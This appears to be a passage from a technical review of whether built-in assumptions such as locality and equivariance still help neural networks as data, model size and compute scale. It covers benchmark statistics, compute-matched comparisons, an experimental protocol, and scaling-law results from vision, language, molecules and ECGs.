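*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from a 2023 conference. More than 80% claimed to outperform earlier methods, typically by about one point. Among papers with a separate test set, the median size was 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation. The estimated probability that the winning method was no better than the runner-up exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that showing a one-point gain takes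 at least eight times the median number of images for classification and ten times for segmentation. They did not have the papers' raw results, so they estimated from other datasets how closely the scores of competing methods agree.

In nnU-Net Revisited, a typical method's score on BTCV had a standard deviation of 2.39 points across the five held-out parts, while the standard deviation between methods' average scores was 2.24 points. Without the three Auto3DSeg entries, which scored very low on some datasets, scores also varied more within methods than between them on LiTS and BraTS. Isensee and colleagues conclude that these datasets are poorly suited to comparing methods.

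This test is somewhat too strict, because the same scans are hard for every method. If one network scores 80, 84 and 86 on three parts and another scores 81, 85 and 87, each has a standard deviation of about 3, yet the second scores exactly 1 higher on every part. A paired comparison, part by part or scan by scan, removes the shared variation.

*U-Bench* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used paired tests to compare 100 U-Net variants with the original on 28 datasets. More than 80% of the variants showed no statistically significant gain on images from the source they had trained on. Gains were larger and more often significant on images from other sources, which suggests that the usual tests on images from the training source miss some real progress. However, the variants kept their pre-trained weights where available, so pre-training may explain part of that gain.

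### Equal in what?

"Equal size" can mean equal numbers of weights, equal arithmetic or equal running time. Results from Wightman and colleagues for ResNet-152 and EfficientNet-B4, a CNN that came from an automated search for efficient designs, show how much the choice matters:

| | ResNet-152 | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 60.2 million | 19.0 million |
| Operations per image | 11.6 billion | 4.2 billion |
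| Images per second | 1,094 | 561 |
| Peak memory | 1.4 gigabytes | 5.1 gigabytes |
| Accuracy with ResNet-50's 600-epoch recipe | 82.0% | 81.6% |
| Accuracy with a better-suited recipe | 82.4% | 82.9% |

EfficientNet-B4 looks far more efficient than ResNet-152 when measured by weights or operations, but ResNet-152 runs nearly twice as fast and is slightly more accurate when both use the shared training recipe. With better-suited recipes, EfficientNet-B4 is more accurate. It also works on larger images, 380 pixels wide instead of 224, so the layers alone don't explain the difference in speed.

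The number of operations is a poor guide to running time because some kinds of layer use the hardware less efficiently. Liu and colleagues note that filters covering one channel each are slower than ordinary filters for the same number of operations. *Do We Need Reformer for Vision?* (2025) also measures training time and memory because a theoretical saving in operations doesn't always shorten the run. Speed can also improve by more than the saving in operations, as it did with EoMT. The Mamba-based networks of Mohammadi Kazaj and colleagues mostly had fewer weights than nnU-Net but took roughly 5 to 20 times as long to train.

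In nnU-Net Revisited, all methods had the same memory limit, but training time ranged from 8 to 233 hours. The effect of extra effort was clearest for Auto3DSeg. On one of the five divisions of KiTS, its best network scored 83.73 after 40 hours, below the original nnU-Net's 86.25 after 9 hours. With manual changes and about 247 hours spread over eight processors, the Auto3DSeg network reached 87.77. A modestly enlarged nnU-Net scored 87.91 after 11 hours.

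Someone choosing a network for a hospital should compare running time and memory. To test an assumption about images, it is better to compare networks with the same number of weights and operations, so that neither has more capacity, and to report running time separately.

### A protocol for testing one bias

In *ArchSpace*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) published a protocol for comparing language-model architectures, and much of it also applies to testing whether locality helps ConvNeXt.

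1. **Build a matched control.** Each 7 by 7 filter combines 49 positions. In the control, it combines 49 positions scattered across the feature map, in the same pattern relative to every output. The control has the same weights, arithmetic and weight sharing, so none of these can explain a difference. Several random patterns are needed in case one is unusually good or bad. The tests of EoSeg had no matched control.

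2. **Give both networks the same tuning budget.** For example, each gets 16 combinations of learning rate and weight penalty, chosen on validation images that are not part of the final test. This rules out a recipe developed for only one of them. Running each network with the other's best recipe as well shows whether the winner depends on the recipe. Wang and colleagues compare networks only when the learning-rate schedule has finished, because earlier rankings can reverse, and they ask researchers to record failed trials.

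3. **Measure the training error without augmentation.** If the local network fits the training images better, easier optimisation may explain its lead. If both fit them equally well, its lead on new images must come from better generalisation, although the optimiser may have contributed to that.

4. **Repeat the final runs.** With a standard deviation of 0.1 points between seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 0.14, so a lead of 0.2 could easily be luck. With five runs of each network, the standard error falls to 0.06. A paired test on the same images, and a second test set, are needed to check for luck in the choice of images.

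5. **Vary the amount of data.** Train both networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of the images, and retune them at each size. If locality saves examples, the local network should reach a given error with fewer images. A single dataset size can't show this, and it may happen to be the one where the local network's lead is largest or smallest. (The next section examines how such leads change with scale.)

6. **Remove the structure that the bias relies on.** After any augmentation, cut each image into the 4 by 4 patches that ConvNeXt uses as its input, and shuffle them in the same way in every image. As with shuffled pixels, a lead that comes from locality should then disappear. If the local network still wins by as much as before, its advantage comes from something else, such as filters that are easier to train.

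## Does the benefit shrink as data, model size and compute grow?

An architecture that wins on a small dataset may lose on a large one. To find out, researchers train the same design at many scales and fit a scaling law to the results. If C is the compute, or the total number of arithmetic operations in training, the simplest law is

L = A · C^(−α)

where L is the loss on test data, A is a constant factor and α is the scaling exponent. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line, with A setting its height and α its slope. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) gives the same form for the number of examples and the number of weights, each with its own exponent.

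### The factor and the exponent

A bias may lower the factor A. Suppose two architectures both have an exponent of 0.10, but one has a factor 1.5 times as large. Its loss is then 1.5 times as high at every compute budget, and it needs 1.5^(1/0.10) = 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 times as much compute to match the other's loss. If both exponents were 0.40, it would need only about 2.8 times as much. When the exponent is small, a modest, constant ratio between losses can therefore correspond to a large difference in compute.

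A bias may also change the exponent. Let one architecture follow 2C^(−0.10) and another 3C^(−0.15), with C in arbitrary units:

| Compute | 2C^(−0.10) | 3C^(−0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.26 | 1.50 |
| 3,325 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The lines cross where C^0.05 = 1.5, which gives C = 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325. Someone who tested both architectures at 100 units would pick the one that does worse at every budget above 3,325.

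Many fits include a floor E, so that L = E + A · C^(−α), because some loss may remain however much compute is available. A hard bias that rules out the right answer raises this floor. *Six Open Questions* gives the example of a network that predicts the energy of a group of atoms. If each atom can receive information only from its nearest neighbours, no amount of training data will teach the network about interactions with more distant atoms.

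The gap between two error rates can shrink in percentage points while their ratio grows, as happened with the randomly drawn networks of Pakman and colleagues. A shrinking gap therefore doesn't prove that a bias has lost its value. Where a gap narrows, as it does between EoMT and its more specialised counterpart, the ratio of error rates needs checking too.

### The case for scale

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation end up ahead by a large margin. Researchers tend to work as if the available computation were fixed, which would make building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and much more of it becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical project. In a passage quoted in *The bitter lesson of AI research*, Sutton applies this argument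 to "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". He says designers should build in only methods that can discover such structure.

In terms of scaling laws, this predicts that hand-built assumptions give a network a better factor but a worse exponent or a higher floor, so that a more general network eventually overtakes it. The original vision transformer (ViT) appeared to follow this pattern. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained it on 1.3 million, 14 million and 303 million images. With the smallest dataset and no strong regularisation, ViTs scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size. ViT-Large also did worse than the smaller ViT-Base on that dataset. ViT-Large and ViT-Base were about equal after pre-training on 14 million images, and the full benefit of the larger model appeared only with 303 million.

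At that scale, the Large ViT scored 87.76% on ImageNet, slightly above the large CNN that the "Huge" version also beat. Its pre-training took only about 7% as much processor time as the CNN's. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". *Scaling MLPs* found that fully connected networks, which assume even less about images, also improved greatly with more pre-training data.

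However, the ViT's disadvantage on small datasets was partly due to its training recipe. When Wightman and colleagues tuned a recipe for each model, a small ViT beat ResNet-50 with ImageNet as the only training data. The amount of data a ViT needs to overtake a CNN therefore depends on the recipe as well as the architecture, and on which CNN it is compared with.

### Convolutional networks with the same compute

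Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, objected that many papers had compared ViTs with weak convolutional baselines, often the original ResNet, and that the strongest ViTs had used much more pre-training compute than any CNN. They pre-trained NFNets, a family of CNNs from about the same time as the first ViTs, on 4 billion labelled images. They left the architecture unchanged and tuned only simple settings such as the learning rate and the number of epochs. The loss on held-out images followed a power law in compute. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the largest network did about as well as published ViTs:

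| Network | Pre-training images | Processor time (thousand core-hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ (CNN) | 4 billion | 110 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | 3 billion | 120 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | 3 billion | 130 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | 3 billion | 280 | 90.45% |

Additional augmentation during fine-tuning raised the CNN's accuracy to 90.4%. The best NFNet had reached 86.8% without extra data, so the CNN also gained a lot from scale.

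Smith and colleagues think their result "reinforces the bitter lesson", because compute and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. The power law still held at the largest budget they tried, so the result does not support the stronger prediction that convolution becomes a handicap.

At this level, however, a small difference in ImageNet accuracy can reflect a large difference in compute. ViT-G/14 used 2.3 times the processor time of ViT-g/14 and gained only 0.25 points, so a difference of 0.1 points could correspond to about 1.4 times the compute. The processor times are also estimates for one kind of chip, and that chip suited the NFNets better than other hardware did. The results show that the two designs are similarly efficient, but not which one is better.

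*CoAtNet* (2021) describes a network that combines convolution with attention. After pre-training on 3 billion images, it reached 90.88% accuracy, compared with 90.45% for ViT-G/14. Some built-in locality was evidently compatible with the best results at that scale.

### Convolution on text

Locality suits images better than language, where a word may depend on another several sentences earlier. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained more than 100 language models based on ten main designs. The models had 15 million to 40 billion weights, and all trained for the same number of steps on the same text.

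The scores below are log-perplexities, which measure how little probability a model gave to the correct text, so lower is better. The lightweight convolution replaces attention with filters that cover nearby words. The Evolved Transformer, which came from an automated search, mixes convolution with attention. The mixture of softmaxes changes only the last step, so that the model combines several sets of probabilities for the next word instead of computing one.

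| Size | Standard transformer | Lightweight convolution | Evolved Transformer | Mixture of softmaxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.47 | 2.50 | 2.45 | 2.37 |
| Small | 2.02 | 2.10 | 2.04 | 1.98 |
| Base | 1.75 | 1.95 | 1.79 | 1.70 |
| Large | 1.61 | 1.76 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| XL | 1.49 | 1.75 | 1.55 | 1.45 |

At the smallest size, the lightweight convolution was almost as good as the standard transformer. At the largest, it was 0.26 worse, even though it used slightly more arithmetic. The Evolved Transformer was better than the standard transformer at first but became worse as the models grew. We would expect this pattern from Sutton's argument if an architecture's built-in assumption fits the data poorly.

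Tay and colleagues also fitted a line to each design's results and found that the standard transformer improved fastest with compute, with a slope of 0.54, compared with 0.43 for the mixture of softmaxes and 0.32 for the lightweight convolution. Yet the mixture of softmaxes had a lower loss than the standard transformer at all five sizes. The standard transformer's better slope would matter only if the two designs' lines cross beyond the tested range and someone trains a model that large. The largest mixture-of-softmaxes model also used about 1.75 times as much arithmetic as the largest standard transformer, which makes its lead at that size hard to interpret.

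The slopes are rough estimates, because most designs were tested at only four or five sizes, and Tay and colleagues admit that they scaled the largest model of one design poorly. The changes in rank are better evidence. Performance on pre-training text also did not predict performance on later tasks. At the largest size, the lightweight convolution scored 64.1 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 81.5 for the standard transformer. Tay and colleagues suggest that these tasks require comparing different parts of the input, which convolutions do badly.

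### An exact symmetry at equal compute

In physics, some assumptions are exactly true. For example, rotating a group of colliding objects along with the direction of gravity rotates their later positions in the same way. Experiments on such problems show whether a correct assumption also becomes less useful as data, model size and compute grow.

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared two transformers on simulated scenes with three to ten rigid objects. Each received the objects' shapes and their positions at two moments, and had to predict their positions at the next. One was an ordinary transformer, while the other had internal values that included geometric quantities such as points, directions and rotations, and layers that were equivariant to rotation, reflection and translation. Both treated the parts of each scene as an unordered set and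 moved each object as a rigid whole, so these assumptions couldn't explain a difference in their results.

For each network, they fitted a law in the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D, where a token is one face of an object's surface:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β

Compute C is proportional to N × D. Spending it all on one leaves the other's term in the loss large, so the best plan increases both. With the ideal split, the loss falls as C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β).

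| | Exponent for weights, α | Exponent for tokens, β | Best loss with compute C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0.909 | 0.379 | 1.03/C^0.268 |
| Equivariant transformer | 0.348 | 0.734 | 0.14/C^0.236 |

At compute budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, the equivariant network's loss was about half that of the ordinary transformer. The ordinary transformer's loss scales as compute to the power −0.268, so it would need about 13 times as much compute to halve its loss.

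The results fit a constant advantage for the equivariant network just as well as a shrinking one, because the uncertainty ranges of the two laws' exponents overlap. Taken literally, the laws imply that the ordinary transformer's loss falls from 2.3 times the equivariant network's at the smallest budget to 1.8 times at the largest. They also imply that the two losses would become equal at about 10²⁷ operations, which is 100 million times the largest budget tested.

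The two transformers also differed in how best to use extra compute. With ten times as much compute, the ordinary transformer should have about 2 times as many weights and train on 5 times as many tokens, while the equivariant transformer should have 4.8 times as many weights and train on 2.1 times as many tokens. Comparing them with the same number of weights and tokens could therefore favour either one, depending on the numbers chosen.

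Brehmer and colleagues then fixed the compute at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the number of unique training tokens from 2 million to 200 billion. With little data, the equivariant network performed far better than the ordinary one. But when the ordinary network trained for thousands of epochs on randomly rotated and shifted copies of the data, it was just as data-efficient. When there was enough data that no example was repeated, this augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant network still performed better.

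So augmentation can make up for missing data, but it doesn't save the compute that equivariance saves. Much the same was true of the shifted copies in Waber and colleagues' study.

The saving may be smaller in practice, because Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations and the equivariant network's many small steps used the processors less efficiently. Two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time. If the ordinary transformer ran ten times as fast for the same number of operations, most of its 13-fold disadvantage would disappear.

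Augmentation may also close the gap between ordinary and equivariant networks on some tasks but not others. In *Equivariance versus Augmentation for Spherical Images*, Gerken, Carlsson and colleagues (2022) projected handwritten digits onto a sphere and rotated them. With enough augmentation, a large ordinary CNN classified the digits as well as a smaller equivariant network. When the networks had to mark which pixels belonged to each digit, the ordinary CNN's performance levelled off well below the equivariant network's, even though the CNN had 5.5 million weights and the equivariant network had about 200,000.

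Classifying the digits requires only invariance to rotation, while marking their pixels requires equivariance, which is stricter. This difference can't fully explain the results, because the task with colliding objects also requires equivariance and augmentation was enough there. The ordinary CNN was also at a disadvantage because it treated the sphere as a flat image, which distorts shapes differently in different places.

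### Better exponents for molecules

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found a larger effect in chemistry. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, they trained networks to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom. Rotating the molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces. The training set contained 34 million examples, and each network normally made only one pass through it. All the networks pass information between nearby atoms.

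| Network | Treatment of rotation | Exponent for data | Exponent for weights | Exponent for compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | No built-in symmetry | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.142 |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.173 |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, which rotation doesn't change | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.255 |
| eSEN | More detailed geometric quantities that rotate in known ways | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.403 |

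Halving the loss takes about 130 times as much compute for the unconstrained network and about 5.6 times as much for eSEN. The ratio between their losses grows by a factor of 1.8 with each tenfold increase in compute, so the benefit of symmetry grows. According to the fitted laws, GemNet-OC is better than eSEN below about 10¹⁶ operations and worse above that, much as in the worked example with two exponents.

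Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found the same ordering of slopes when they measured training time instead of operations, which answers the main objection to Brehmer and colleagues' count.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried to teach the unconstrained network the symmetry by penalizing its errors on five randomly rotated copies of every molecule. This increased training compute sixfold and left the compute exponent unchanged, so at equal compute the loss was about 1.3 times as high as without the penalty. In another test, they repeated 1% of the data 100 times. Without augmentation, the unconstrained network overfitted and stopped following its power law. Random rotations restored the original exponent of about 0.14, but eSEN's lead continued to grow.

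The effect of rotation is surprisingly large. In the theory of Favero and colleagues, the exponent is inversely proportional to the number of inputs in the learner's filter. A molecule of 50 atoms has 150 coordinates, and rotation accounts for only three of them. If the same rule applied here, removing those three would raise the exponent by about 2%, but the measured compute exponent nearly tripled. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh acknowledge that they have no theory to explain this.

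The networks differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC, for example, considers four atoms at a time, and the unconstrained network got worse with depth while the equivariant ones improved. The unconstrained network also isn't a transformer, because transformers were unstable on this task. Some of the difference in exponents could therefore come from a weak baseline. A comparison within eSEN is less open to this objection. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh raised the maximum order of its geometric quantities from 2 to 4, which adds geometric detail, its compute exponent also improved. But this compares levels of detail in networks that are all equivariant, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of equivariance itself.

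### Do exponents depend on architecture?

Papers from 2026 disagree about what generally determines scaling exponents. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that the exponents of today's scaling laws are fixed and have general causes, and that changes to the architecture or the data affect only the multiplying factors. This hypothesis comes mainly from work on language models. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that exponents seem to depend more on the data than on details of the architecture. It adds that existing theory only partly explains this and that the theory's rigorous results don't yet cover transformers.

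*Coupled Scaling* (2026) treats the force-field results as evidence that the exponents differ between architectures. It notes that the results don't show whether each architecture has its own floor above zero, or why the exponents differ. The paper suggests the reason may be how easily each architecture can represent the structure of the task. It also describes a 2022 study of machine translation in which the data exponent mostly stayed the same across the architectures tested.

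The optimiser is another possible cause of different exponents. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a simple model, a weighted sum of random features, with five optimisers. With the same model and data, optimisers that rescale their steps to speed up slow directions consistently gave larger exponents. It isn't known whether this carries over to large language models. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used the same kind of optimiser for all their networks, but it may have suited some better than others. They tuned the learning rate and batch size for three of the networks and took eSEN's settings from earlier papers.

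Collecting scaling exponents from separate studies won't show whether the benefit shrinks with scale. *The Illusion of Replacement* examines four scaling studies of general-purpose models for structured data, such as time series and graphs. No two measured the same quantity over the same range against the same baseline. None measured how the gap between the general-purpose model and a specialised architecture with a matching bias changes with size, which is needed to tell whether scale replaces bias.

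### Visual cortex

Convergence between architectures is clearest in studies that compare networks with the brain. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) tested more than 600 vision networks on eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. It measured how well a weighted sum of a network's internal values predicts the brain's response to an image. After little pre-training, the architectures differed greatly, with CORnet-S, a convolutional network modelled on the visual system, doing well and ViTs doing badly. With more images and compute, the gaps shrank, and ViTs could overtake CORnet-S.

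An earlier study, *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024), reported the same trend and found that ResNets and EfficientNets resembled the brain quite well even before training. The two studies aren't independent, because Gokce and colleagues took most of their models from the earlier project.

The scores for all architectures also levelled off as pre-training grew. Some of the convergence may therefore reflect the limits of the measure or of the training task, since networks near the same ceiling will score alike even if they still differ. The scores measure how closely the networks resemble the brain, so they don't show that the networks' accuracy on a task converged.

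### Electrocardiograms

Results from heart recordings are mixed. In *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026) trained more than 120 models with 20,000 to 200 million weights on up to about 2 million electrocardiograms. They compared one-dimensional ResNets with transformers. They also compared training on doctors' labels with self-supervised training, which needs no labels. To test how well the models transferred, they froze them and trained a simple classifier on top for each of eleven other datasets.

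On those datasets, the exponent for the number of weights was 1.3 times as large for ResNets as for transformers when trained with labels, and 2.5 times as large when trained without them. To match the benefit a ResNet gets from ten times as many weights, a transformer would need 19 times as many with labels and 288 times as many without. ResNets also had the lowest loss at most sizes. The exponent for the amount of data depended more on the training method than on the architecture, and was 4 to 16 times as large with self-supervised training as with labels.

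Even so, self-supervised transformers overtook the ResNets at very large sizes. This can happen despite the ResNets' larger exponent if their loss levels off at a higher floor. Suppose that, with N weights, a ResNet's loss is 0.5 + N^(−0.5) and a transformer's is 0.4 + N^(−0.2). With 100 weights, the ResNet's loss is 0.60 and the transformer's is 0.80. With a million, they are 0.50 and 0.46, because the ResNet has almost reached its floor of 0.5 while the transformer is still improving toward 0.4.

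In the comparison without labels, the two architectures were also trained on different tasks. The ResNets learned to recognise that two segments came from the same recording, while the transformers learned to fill in hidden heartbeats. The same network might scale differently on each task. The comparison with labels is cleaner, and it favours the ResNets by a smaller ratio of 1.3. When Li, Bonassi and colleagues tested the labelled models on new recordings from the original dataset, the ResNet clearly learned faster from data, with an exponent of 0.39 against 0.129 for the transformer. Halving the part of the loss above the floor would take about 6 times as much data for the ResNet and more than 200 times as much for the transformer.

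### Transformers tuned to one task

Teney and colleagues tuned the nonlinear functions inside transformers to one task at a time and also varied the size of their models. On some of the algorithmic tasks, the tuned design helped most in narrow networks, because the standard transformer lost accuracy more quickly than the tuned one as width fell. With enough width, the standard design could partly make up for its poorly matched bias.

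Simple children's stories gave a different pattern. These are the gains from tuning, in percentage points of accuracy at predicting the next piece of text:

| Layers | Width 128 | Width 256 | Width 512 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +0.6 | −0.1 | +2.2 |
| 4 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +2.4 |

The gain did not shrink steadily as models grew, and the widest models gained the most. But it was larger early in training, so longer training may remove more of it. All these models are tiny by current standards, and Teney and colleagues accept that the differences may vanish with more data.
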